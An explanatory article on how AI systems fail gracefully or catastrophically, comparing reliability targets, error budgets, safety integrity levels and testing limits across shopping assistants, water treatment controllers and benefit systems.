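# Graceful and catastrophic failure of AI systems: reliability in consumer applications, critical infrastructure and public services

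## What it means for an AI system to fail gracefully or catastrophically

An AI system fails when it does not deliver the service its users need. It may give a wrong answer, answer too late to be useful, or not answer at all. Every system fails sometimes, so engineers plan for how failures will affect the people who depend on it. A system degrades gracefully when it loses some function or quality, by design, while its most important functions continue. A failure is catastrophic when its consequences are grave and largely irreversible. Most of this vocabulary is older than modern machine learning and comes from dependability engineering, a branch of computing whose practitioners formed a joint committee on terminology in 1980.

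### Three kinds of use, and an example of each

A consumer application, such as a shopping site, is a product that people choose for their own purposes and can replace with another. United States law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cites the same statute. A public service is one that a public body provides or guarantees to people who are entitled to it, and those people can rarely get it elsewhere.

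Consumer applications, critical infrastructure and public services overlap. A municipal water works, for example, is both infrastructure and a public service. *The Invisible Backbone* describes AI as embedded in government operations, critical infrastructure and private business, and a single language model, rented over the internet, could serve all three. A system's category also doesn't determine how bad its failure will be. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) contrasts a bank's model, whose failure might send a customer a needless fraud alert, with a utility's control system, whose failure might cut off power or water. American policy counts both banking and utilities as critical infrastructure, so the difference in severity comes from what each system does.

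Three invented systems illustrate the comparison. For each, it helps to separate a wrong output, a late output and no output. These correspond roughly to the content, timing and halt failures described in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004).

A shopping assistant uses a language model to search a shop's catalogue and fill a basket. If it picks the wrong phone charger, the customer returns it and loses some time and perhaps the postage. If it answers late, the customer is annoyed, and if it doesn't answer at all, the customer uses the ordinary search box. But an assistant that wrongly describes a cake as nut-free could put someone in hospital.

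A chlorine controller at a water works reads the water's flow, cloudiness and remaining chlorine, and resets the dosing pump every few minutes. Too low a dose lets germs reach the taps, and too high a dose can make the water harmful to drink. Residents may not find out about either error for some time. A late output is also wrong, because a dose calculated for the water of twenty minutes ago goes into different water. If the controller sends no output, the effect depends on how the pump responds. The works can probably carry on for a while in steady conditions if the pump holds its last setting, but if the pump stops, water keeps flowing without disinfectant.

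A benefit system processes claim forms and public records to decide who receives how much. A wrong refusal can leave a household unable to pay its rent, an overpayment can become a debt years later, and one misapplied rule affects everyone whose circumstances match it. For a claimant without savings, a late payment is as harmful as a refusal until it arrives. If the system produces no decisions, claims pile up until caseworkers take them over, which is possible only if the agency still employs enough of them.

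### From fault to error to failure

Avižienis and colleagues describe how systems go wrong as a causal chain of faults, errors and failures. A *failure* occurs when the delivered service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is what investigators judge to be the cause of the error.

Suppose slime coats the chlorine probe at the water works. The slime is the fault, and it makes the probe report 0.2 milligrams per litre when the true figure is 0.6. The controller stores 0.2, which is the error. It then raises the dose, and raises it again because the reading hardly responds. The failure occurs when water with too much chlorine enters the mains.

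The chain often breaks before it gets that far. A fault can lie dormant for years, like a mistake in code that runs only on 29 February. A new reading can overwrite an error, or a second probe can expose it. The chain also repeats from one component to the next. The probe's failure is a fault for the controller, and the over-chlorinated water is in turn a fault for a brewery that draws on the mains.

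A system can also fail while fully meeting its specification, if the specification describes the job badly. If an agency misreads a regulation and builds that misreading into its benefit system, the software will pass every test and still pay claimants the wrong amounts. People may discover the problem only through its consequences, and they may disagree about whether the system failed.

Other fields use the same three words differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human mistake and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. This reverses the first two steps of the chain, so a reader of incident reports has to check which order the writer is using.

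### Reliability, availability, safety and resilience

Under the 2004 definition, a system can fail and still be dependable if its failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable. Dependability has several components, and a design that improves one can worsen another.

*Reliability* is continuity of correct service. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US standards agency NIST adopts a definition of reliability as performance without failure for a given time interval, under given conditions. A chlorine controller that keeps the dose within limits for ninety days of ordinary river water has shown some reliability under those conditions, but none during floods.

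*Availability* is readiness for correct service. A shopping assistant that crashes once an hour and restarts within a second is available about 99.97 per cent of the time. But it is unreliable, and anyone in the middle of a conversation when it crashes has to start again.

*Safety* is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Avižienis and colleagues say that safety can conflict with availability. For example, a lift that stops between floors with its brakes locked is safe but completely unavailable, because the brakes that protect the passengers also take it out of service.

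Laprie, in a separate presentation, defines *resilience* as the persistence of dependability through functional, environmental or technological changes. NIST's definition covers systems that withstand unexpected events or "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". A benefit system would be resilient in this sense if it kept deciding claims correctly when their number tripled in a recession, perhaps more slowly and with the most urgent first.

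### Why graceful and catastrophic are not opposites

"Graceful" describes how a system loses function, while "catastrophic" describes what happens to people and things as a result. Reference works tend to contrast the two words. TechTarget's *graceful degradation*, for example, fairly describes the purpose of graceful degradation as preventing catastrophic failure.

The engineering definitions support this. *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation* (Shelton and Koopman, 2002) describes a system that sheds non-critical features as parts fail and preserves the critical ones. This definition includes no measure of harm, whereas Avižienis and colleagues grade failures by comparing the harm with the benefit of correct service, without regard to speed. In a minor failure, the harm is about as large as that benefit, as when an assistant that usually saves a customer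 ten minutes wastes ten instead. In a catastrophic failure, the harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit, or too great to compare.

Sorting failures by the pace of the loss and by the consequences gives four cases.

| | Tolerable consequences | Grave consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt loss of function** | A train loses its signal and brakes to a halt. Passengers arrive late. | A power grid collapses within seconds and whole countries lose supply. |
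| **Gradual loss of function** | A shopping assistant under heavy load takes eight seconds to answer instead of one. | A chlorine controller drifts for weeks, a little further from the right dose each day. |

The train is the standard example of a fail-safe design, one that enters a safe state when something goes wrong. Stopping abruptly does no harm in that case, but this isn't true of every machine. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence (2026)*, a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load.

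A recent example of a grid collapse is the blackout of 28 April 2025, when Spain and Portugal lost all power. According to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, a group of generators around Granada supplying 355 megawatts disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 more a second later. At 12:33:19 the peninsula fell out of step with the rest of the European grid. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first of these disconnections, its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, but it could not undo any injury or death the outage caused. ENTSO-E's summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), does not list AI among the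 causes, which include oscillations, poor voltage control and generator disconnections.

Spain and Portugal both had automatic load shedding, a mechanism for graceful degradation that cuts off some customers to save supply for the rest. It worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because this was a cascade of excessive voltage, the first of its kind in Europe. *Graceful degradation via versions* (Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2007) describes the general problem for computer networks. A fault-tolerant system is correct only under assumptions about which failures can occur, and real failures sometimes violate them. The paper proposes specifying in advance what the system should still do when that happens. The Iberian case suggests that plans for degradation also depend on assumptions about which failures can occur.

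The drifting controller is gradual without being graceful. Nobody designed the drift, and the function it erodes is the one that matters most. Slowness should in principle leave time to intervene, but only if somebody is watching the right quantity. (Even the Iberian collapse looks less sudden on a longer view, since significant voltage variations had begun at 10:30 that morning.)

A system that degrades in an orderly way, as designed, can also cause grave harm. If the benefit system, when overloaded, kept deciding simple claims and set complicated ones aside, an engineer might reasonably call this graceful because most of the service would survive. But the complicated claims might well come from people who are ill, separated or homeless, and some of them would lose a home while they waited. Someone has to decide which functions are critical and for whom.

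### Failures that trigger no alarm

Ordinary monitoring catches systems that stop. A supervising program asks the service every few seconds whether it is running, counts error messages and measures response times. This works well for crashes. It does little for a silent failure, a wrong output that arrives on time, looks normal and triggers no alarm. (Avižienis and colleagues call this an "unsignaled" failure and keep "silent" for a system that produces nothing, which is close to the reverse of current usage.)

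Conventional software also fails silently, but learned models make the problem worse because they return a plausible output for almost any input, even nonsense. Given such input, a conventional program would more often halt with an error. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, includes cases in which the service dropped turns of a conversation or substituted a cheaper model while returning a success code and passing every standard health check.

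Nobody can say with much confidence how common silent failures are. *Evaluation Blindness (2026)* classes half of its incidents as silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later. *FailureAtlas* has only two silent entries. Both catalogues contain only failures that somebody eventually found, so the true share could be higher than either suggests. *When Errors Become Narratives (2026)* followed one language-model system in production through 22 incidents and counted at least 28 occasions on which an error signal existed somewhere in the system but never reached a person in a form they could act on. New cases kept appearing at a roughly constant rate as the operators added defences. This result comes from a single system, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix silent failures one by one.

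Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those in which it is used, is a major source of silent failures. Suppose that engineers train the chlorine controller on three years of records from a river in normal weather, and then a flood washes soil and leaves into the water. Organic matter uses up chlorine, so the water needs a larger dose. The controller still computes a dose promptly, but it uses relationships that no longer hold. Every component is working as built, so a crash detector would not raise an alarm. In the chain from fault to failure, the fault is an omission in the description of the environment, and it lay dormant until the flood. Sardana (2026) writes in *Mission-Critical AI*, an opinion piece, that a model can stay operational "while becoming progressively wrong".

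The best measurement of the harm done by undetected failures comes from online retail. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models as agents, which work through a task by calling software tools and using the results. They were concerned that a tool might change after developers had finished building the agent. In their example, a user mostly watches local football, and one of the videos mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. An update to the profiling tool then changes the user's recorded interest from "local sports" to "blockchain". The new label is valid and plausible, so it doesn't trigger an alert.

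In one study, researchers replayed recorded runs of nine real e-commerce workflows, stopping at 167 different points. At each point they gave the agent the correct value, a plausible wrong value (a silent error) or an error message (an open error), then let it continue. The models completed 72 to 83 per cent of tasks with correct values, 51 to 56 per cent with open errors and 28 to 40 per cent with silent ones. They flagged a problem and tried to act on it in 47 to 59 per cent of runs with open errors, against 21 to 34 per cent with silent ones. Since the two error conditions differed only in whether the failure was visible, the gap is good evidence that errors do more damage when they are silent.

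Some of the wrong values did no harm. For example, an average viewing time of 64 seconds instead of 77 changed nothing where the threshold was 60, so the error did not become a failure. But an automated judge found that 87 per cent of the substitutions would have changed the result, such as which product the agent recommended. Wrong categories were especially damaging, perhaps because a category looks odd only to someone who remembers the rest of the case.

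Zhang and colleagues also told three of the models to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable. The models then questioned and re-fetched more values, but they completed only slightly more tasks, and one completed no more. Even these results may overstate how well agents would do in other cases, because the agents in the experiment could get uncorrupted data by calling the original tool again. In the football example the tool itself has changed, and a second call would presumably return "blockchain" again.

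## How much failure each use can tolerate

Engineers can't remove every failure, so they set a limit on how often each kind may happen. The limit depends on how much harm the failure does, how often the conditions for it arise, and how many people it can affect and for how long. Companies that run websites or chemical plants both set such limits, but they count different things, and both now use AI systems.

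### Deriving a target from severity, frequency and exposure

The simplest measure of risk multiplies frequency by severity. *Concepts and Requirements*, a university summary of a chapter from Marvin Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, expresses this as R = λ × S, where λ is how often a dangerous situation arises and S is the average harm when it does. A protective device that fails with probability p when needed reduces the risk to R = λ × S × p. The designer chooses a tolerable R and solves for p.

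The summary gives the example of a fire pump. A fire breaks out once in 20 years and takes three hours to put out. The pump has a 2 per cent chance of not starting and a further 1 per cent chance of breaking down in each hour it runs, so it fails in about 5 per cent of fires, or one unchecked fire every 400 years.

Whether this is good enough depends on how many people an unchecked fire would kill. One criterion in the summary is fewer than 10 deaths per 100 million hours of exposure, which is the time that 1,000 people spend at work if they work 2,000 hours a year for 50 years. If 100 people work in the building, they spend 200,000 hours a year there in total, so the criterion allows 0.02 deaths a year. If an unchecked fire would kill two of them, there would be 0.1 deaths a year without a pump, and a pump that fails in one fire out of five would be enough. If an unchecked fire would kill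 20, the pump could fail in only one fire out of 50, and the pump in the example would not be good enough.

Exposure matters just as much. Suppose a water company applied the same criterion to a town of 50,000 people and counted them as exposed around the clock because they always depend on the supply. The criterion would allow about 44 deaths a year, which nobody would accept. An hourly limit that is reasonable for workers, who are exposed only during their shifts, can be far too loose for residents.

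Regulators often avoid drawing a single line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risk into three regions, which its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains for sites with major accident hazards. The HSE rejects risks in the top region, treats those in the bottom region as broadly acceptable, and tolerates those in the middle only if the operator has made them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This roughly means that any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

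### Error budgets

Operators of online services usually decide how much failure to tolerate by considering what users will notice and what an improvement would cost. They set a service-level objective (SLO), such as answering 99.9 per cent of requests successfully. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the error budget, the share of requests that may fail. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) converts such percentages into downtime. A target of 99.9 per cent allows 43.2 minutes a month, or 8.76 hours a year, while 99.99 per cent allows 4.32 minutes a month.

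Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the same book, explains how a team uses the budget. Product managers set the objective for each quarter, and a monitoring system measures what the service achieves. If the objective is for 99.999 per cent of requests to succeed and one problem causes 0.0002 per cent of the quarter's requests to fail, that problem has used a fifth of the budget. Developers may release new features until the budget runs out, after which they pause releases and work on reliability. This rule resolves a conflict between developers, who are judged on speed, and reliability engineers, who are judged on stability.

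Google treats a service's reliability target as both a minimum and a maximum. It reasons that each step up in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the one before, and that a customer whose phone works 99 per cent of the time can't tell a 99.99 per cent service from a 99.999 per cent one. For a service with $1 million in revenue, moving from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent brings in about $900, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than that.

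This is sensible when a failed request loses a little revenue and mildly annoys the user. It works less well when failures differ in severity, as Google acknowledges with the example of an app that stores contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers fix the problem while the app keeps running. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down. Doing so deliberately uses up the budget to stop a worse failure that the budget doesn't measure.

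A budget based on successful requests also misses silent failures, so a shopping assistant could meet its SLO every month while recommending the wrong charger to thousands of people. Its owner needs a separate target for correct answers and a way to check whether answers are correct.

### What the major AI services achieve

The companies that rent out AI models publish their uptime. Anthropic (2026) reported on 26 August that over the previous 90 days its Claude website had been up 99.36 per cent of the time and the interface that other companies' software uses (the API) 99.46 per cent. An earlier copy of its status page shows that the figures were lower in June, at 98.82 per cent for the website and 99.17 per cent for the API. The August figures correspond to almost 14 hours of downtime for the website and nearly 12 for the API, whereas 99.9 per cent uptime would allow 2.16 hours over 90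 days.

OpenAI (2026) reported better figures of 99.91 per cent for ChatGPT and 99.99 per cent for its APIs from December 2025 to March 2026. These are averages over all models, customer tiers and types of error, so a customer who relied on one model may have had less reliable service. They also predate a week in July when The Next Web (2026) counted four disruptions in four days. The two companies' figures also cover different periods, so they are weak evidence that one company is more reliable than the other. Problems were still occurring in November, when Anthropic logged about two and a half hours of them across its main products in one afternoon.

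A shop can tolerate any of these numbers, since customers can use the ordinary search box instead. A waterworks whose controller relied on a model accessed through Anthropic's API would have lacked dependable output for the equivalent of nearly 12 hours that summer, so it would need another way to set the dose.

### Safety targets

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how often they may fail dangerously. The limits for each level differ between functions that act only occasionally and those that act often or continuously.

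| Level | Used at most once a year: probability of failing when needed | Used more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

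The fire pump belongs in the middle column because it sits idle for years, and a fault in it hurts nobody until there is a fire. A chlorine controller belongs in the right-hand column if nothing else would stop a wrong dose from reaching the town. A dangerous failure of such a function leads to the hazard almost at once. *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, by the automation company Omron, explains that the rate of dangerous failures then equals the rate of hazards, and has to be low enough by itself to meet the tolerable risk.

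The standard's fifth part, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), offers several numerical and qualitative methods for choosing a safety integrity level (SIL). The choice of method depends on the industry and the circumstances. As the SIL rises, suppliers also have to submit their design, production and testing procedures to closer examination, because a failure rate may not capture design mistakes, which don't occur at random.

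Aviation has the best-known target of this kind. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for large aircraft, grades failures by the severity of their effects and sets a maximum probability for each grade.

| Failure condition | Effect on passengers | Permitted probability per flight hour, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement |
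| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 1 in a billion or less |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems. That gave one in 10 million for all system failures together. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion.

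The limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours is based on a rough accident rate, a rough percentage and a guess that an aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions. It applies to each condition separately. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million flight hours, so the expected number of occurrences of any one condition at the limit is 0.09. This fits the FAA's verbal standard that a catastrophic condition should not be expected to occur in the life of the fleet. If all 100 conditions existed and each were exactly at the limit, the expected total would be nine.

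The FAA has kept the values because aircraft designed to them have had an acceptable safety record, but it warns against relying on them alone. A design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however low the failure's calculated probability, and an applicant can't rely on a favorable calculation if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA uses the values as guides for judging designs and says they aren't its goals for the accident rate.

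This is very different from an error budget. An aircraft maker whose calculated probability is well below the limit has complied, but it can't use the remaining margin to release faster. Like an error budget, ALARP does let an operator stop when further improvement becomes disproportionately expensive, but the operator must first get out of the unacceptable region, whatever that costs.

### What 99.9 per cent means in each example

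Suppose the shopping assistant makes a million recommendations a day and 99.9 per cent of them are correct, which leaves 1,000 mistakes a day. If nearly all of these are phone chargers that don't fit, the shop can refund the customers and treat the refunds as a normal business cost. But if one mistake in 10,000 is a cake wrongly described as nut-free, the assistant makes a dangerous mistake every ten days, with almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

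The chlorine controller makes a decision every minute, or 1,440 a day. With the same accuracy, it would make 1.44 wrong decisions a day, or 0.06 an hour. The upper limit of SIL 2 for a continuous function is one dangerous failure per million hours. If every wrong decision were hazardous, the controller would exceed this limit by a factor of 60,000.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that every wrong decision is hazardous. If the dose is slightly off for one minute, the affected water mixes with the water before and after it and probably harms nobody. If only one wrong decision in 1,000 were hazardous, the controller would still exceed the limit, but only by a factor of 60. To choose a sensible target, the engineers first have to specify how large an error must be, and how long it must last, to be dangerous.

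Timing matters as well. At 99.9 per cent, the controller makes about 526 wrong decisions a year. Scattered over the year, these might have no effect on anyone. But if they all came in a row, during a flood for instance, the town would receive wrongly treated water for almost nine hours. Both years have the same accuracy, so an average can't tell the operator which one to expect. A target for the longest unbroken run of wrong doses would be more useful. (Showing that a learned model meets any such target is a further problem.)

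Neither SIL bands nor error budgets suit the benefit system well. If it makes 2 million decisions a year with 99.9 per cent accuracy, 2,000 are wrong. SIL bands are for physical dangers and don't set a tolerable failure rate for evictions, while an error budget would treat wrong decisions about 2,000 households as acceptable. The overall accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or all come from one misread rule.

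### The argument for stricter targets in infrastructure

Many people would say that infrastructure obviously needs stricter targets than consumer products. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Failures of infrastructure can do more severe harm than failures of consumer products.
2. More of the harm is irreversible.
3. The people at risk haven't agreed to it and can't easily go elsewhere.
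4. One failure can harm many people at once.
5. The more a failure has these features, the more rarely its operator should let it happen.
6. So infrastructure needs stricter targets than consumer products do.

At their worst, AI failures in critical infrastructure do more harm than those in consumer applications. A city without water is worse off than a shopper with the wrong charger. But some of a utility's work is low-stakes. A model that drafts the water company's newsletter can fail every week without hurting anyone.

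Multiplying how often a failure happens by how severe it is can miss whether the harm is reversible. Refunds and back payments make up for many errors, but they can't undo an illness. Pendleton and colleagues worry that infrastructure is becoming less reversible as AI gradually displaces human workers, because fewer people will be there to intervene in time or change course. On this view, a target set today could be too loose in ten years even if the model's error rate stayed the same.

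Consent changes how much risk people regard as acceptable. The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* cites estimates from around 2015 that smoking killed about 100,000 people a year in the UK, where about 12 million people smoked, or roughly one death a year for every 120 smokers. The course asks whether a similar risk would be acceptable on the railways, and surely no railway could operate with it. Residents are more like rail passengers than smokers, and they have even less choice because they can't easily stop using water. But consent is a matter of degree. The course notes that many smokers find the risk unacceptable and are trying to stop, and few people who install a shopping assistant know how often it is wrong.

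The idea that harm to many people at once is especially bad is more controversial. One accident that kills 100 people and 100 accidents that kill one person each kill the same number of people. Still, there are practical reasons to treat the single accident as worse. It can fill every hospital in the area, and neighbours who would normally help each other all need help. Small accidents also give engineers a chance to learn before the next one. The FAA's scale reflects a similar judgment, since the permitted probability is 100 times smaller for multiple deaths than for a small number of serious or fatal injuries.

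The argument is good for controllers of water, power and similar services. Its weakness is that it draws a conclusion about a whole category of systems from premises about features of particular failures.

### A consumer product with a billion users

One objection to this division is that a consumer product may do grave harm simply because so many people use it. *Concepts and Requirements* lists two relevant measures. *Individual risk per annum* is the chance that a given person dies from a hazard in a year, and *potential loss of life* is the expected number of deaths a year from an activity. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and contributes to the death of one in a million of them each year. The individual risk is only one in a million, but the potential loss of life is 1,000 a year. A waterworks that exposed 50,000 residents to the same individual risk would cause one death every 20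 years on average.

Even aviation's target would be lenient if applied per conversation instead of per flight hour. If the billion users each had one conversation a day, one fatal failure per billion conversations would mean about one death a day.

These rates are invented, but families in the United States have sued over this kind of harm. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. Both families allege that a chatbot contributed to the death. The parties in Garcia's case agreed to settle in January 2026, and OpenAI denied liability in the Raine case in November 2025. We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases because allegations and settlements don't establish that a chatbot caused a death.

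They do show that calling an application "consumer" is a poor reason to set a loose reliability target. A suicide is as severe and irreversible as a death from contaminated water, and consent is doubtful when the user is 14. Unlike the harm from a poisoned water supply, this harm is spread over many places and dates, which in principle gives the company time to notice a pattern and correct it. But a bad update to a popular model can reach all its users within days.

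The harm a chatbot does is harder to measure than the harm from a fault at a water treatment plant, where an engineer can trace an overdose of chlorine to a pump and a time. Among a billion people, some will take their own lives whatever software they use, and a chatbot might make things worse for some of them and better for others. To set a numerical target, a company would have to estimate how many deaths would not have happened without the chatbot. This makes it harder to know whether the product is safe enough, but it is not a reason to tolerate more deaths.

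### Targets for uses and targets for products

If the severity of a failure depends on what a system does, the system's reliability target should mostly depend on its use. Aviation already works this way. The FAA sets no probability requirement for the failure of passenger entertainment, even though it is on the same aircraft as the flight controls. But the maker has to show that the entertainment system can't start a fire, shock passengers or interfere with important equipment. If its separation from that equipment is doubtful, the FAA expects a more formal assessment or a different design.

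Google makes a similar distinction for Bigtable, its storage system. Some services read from it while a user waits, and others use it for analysis that can run overnight. Google runs the same software for both but gives the first group more spare capacity. It estimates that the less reliable version can cost as little as 10 to 50 per cent as much as the more reliable one. AI companies may be starting to make the same distinction. Anthropic's service for government customers had 100.0 per cent uptime in the 90 days to 26 August, well above that of its public website, though a smaller or steadier load could also explain the difference.

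The same method can still cover all these uses, with numbers that change with the hazard. The HSE received more than 150 responses when it consulted on extending its three regions of risk beyond the nuclear industry. According to the HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, nobody identified an area where the criteria would cause difficulties.

This approach is harder to apply to general-purpose AI, because the maker doesn't fully control how it is used. A customer can ask a shopping assistant whether a cake is safe for a child with a nut allergy, and an assistant that answers is giving medical advice. Its owner can keep the loose target for chargers only by separating the two uses, for example by having the assistant show the manufacturer's allergen label and add nothing of its own. Otherwise, the stricter target has to apply to the whole assistant.

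Some harm also can't be seen from within a single use. Suppose that 20,000 businesses each offer 50,000 customers an assistant built on the same model, and that it contributes to one death a year per million customers. A typical business would see one death in 20 years and could reasonably attribute it to chance. Across all the businesses there would be 1,000 deaths a year, and the company that makes the model is best placed to notice. That company needs a target for the total, as well as any target each business sets for its own use.

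## Whether a reliability target can be shown to be met

Choosing a target takes a few lines of arithmetic. Showing that a system meets it is much harder, and for the strictest targets may be impossible before the system goes into use. The obvious method is to run the system, count its failures and estimate its reliability from the count.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, that the uses are independent of each other, and that engineers have watched n uses without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean run would be a surprising piece of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5 per cent chance, so the largest plausible p solves

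(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. A system with a failure probability above this bound would complete n trials without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time.

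Loose targets are easy to check this way. To show that the shopping assistant gets at least 99.9 per cent of its recommendations right, its owner needs 3,000 checked recommendations without a mistake. To show that the nut-allergy error occurs no more than once in 10 million recommendations, the rate assumed earlier, the owner would need 30 million checked recommendations without that error. The shop makes that many in a month, but somebody would have to check them all.

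An agency that audits 3,000 random benefit decisions and finds no mistakes can also claim an overall error rate below one in 1,000. But the audit may have missed a rule that the system misreads. If the rule applies to one case in 5,000, there is a 55 per cent chance that the sample contains no such case. In a year of 2 million decisions, the system would get 400 wrong, all for the same kind of household.

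For the chlorine controller, each trial is an hour of operation. Showing that it meets a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours takes 3 million hours without such a failure, or about 342 years on one unit. A single failure during that test would raise the requirement to about 541 years. Water companies could share the testing by running 342 identical controllers for a year, but only if all of them faced the conditions in which the target has to hold. Aviation's limit of one dangerous failure per billion hours would take about 342,000 years to test on one unit.

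### Testing software for very high reliability

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of the American space agency NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing until the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and they noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten.

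Butler and Finelli used data from six experimental programs to test whether developers could do better by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent as the experimenters removed bugs. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would have taken about 340,000 years. The quickest of the six programs would have needed 45,000 years.

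Testing finds the most frequent faults first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate, so each gain in reliability took more testing than the last. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule this out by testing is to run the repaired program for a long time.

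Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which combines test results with what the engineers believed beforehand. For an observer with no prior knowledge, they derive a probability of t₀/(t + t₀) that a system will survive another t hours after running for t₀ hours without failure. A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand, and a 95 per cent chance of only about 53 more. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure has to observe a billion first, or start with very good reasons for confidence.

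A good record with earlier products is one possible reason. But if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same statistical approach gives an 11 in 12 chance that it will succeed again, which is well short of near-certainty. Combining a good record with a long test without failures helps, though Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the improvement is not dramatic.

Simulation can partly solve this problem. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that a slow system can be testable if engineers can run it much faster than real time. The chlorine controller makes one decision a minute, so 3 million hours contain 180 million decisions. If a simulator took a tenth of a second per decision, the whole test would take 208 days on one computer.

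In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their argument and agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but engineers also have to trust the simulated conditions and the program that judges each answer. If the simulator doesn't include realistic floods, 342 years of simulated operation would provide evidence only about ordinary weather. Littlewood and Strigini also say that the highest reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence available and how much confidence people want. They reject the common reading of their work as setting a fixed limit.

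*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. So the 1993 papers are good evidence against one-in-a-billion claims for complex software, but much weaker evidence against one-in-a-thousand claims.

### Evidence from driverless cars

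The same statistics apply to miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety, using American figures for 2013 as the benchmark.

| What the test would show, with 95 per cent confidence | Miles needed for deaths (human rate: 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Miles needed for reported injuries (human rate: 77 per 100 million miles) |
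|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, given no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20 per cent below the human rate (with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row applies the rule of three again. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

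*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on the Gaussian distribution, which it calls inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This objection applies to the lower rows of the table but not to the first, which Kalra and Paddock derived from an exact formula.

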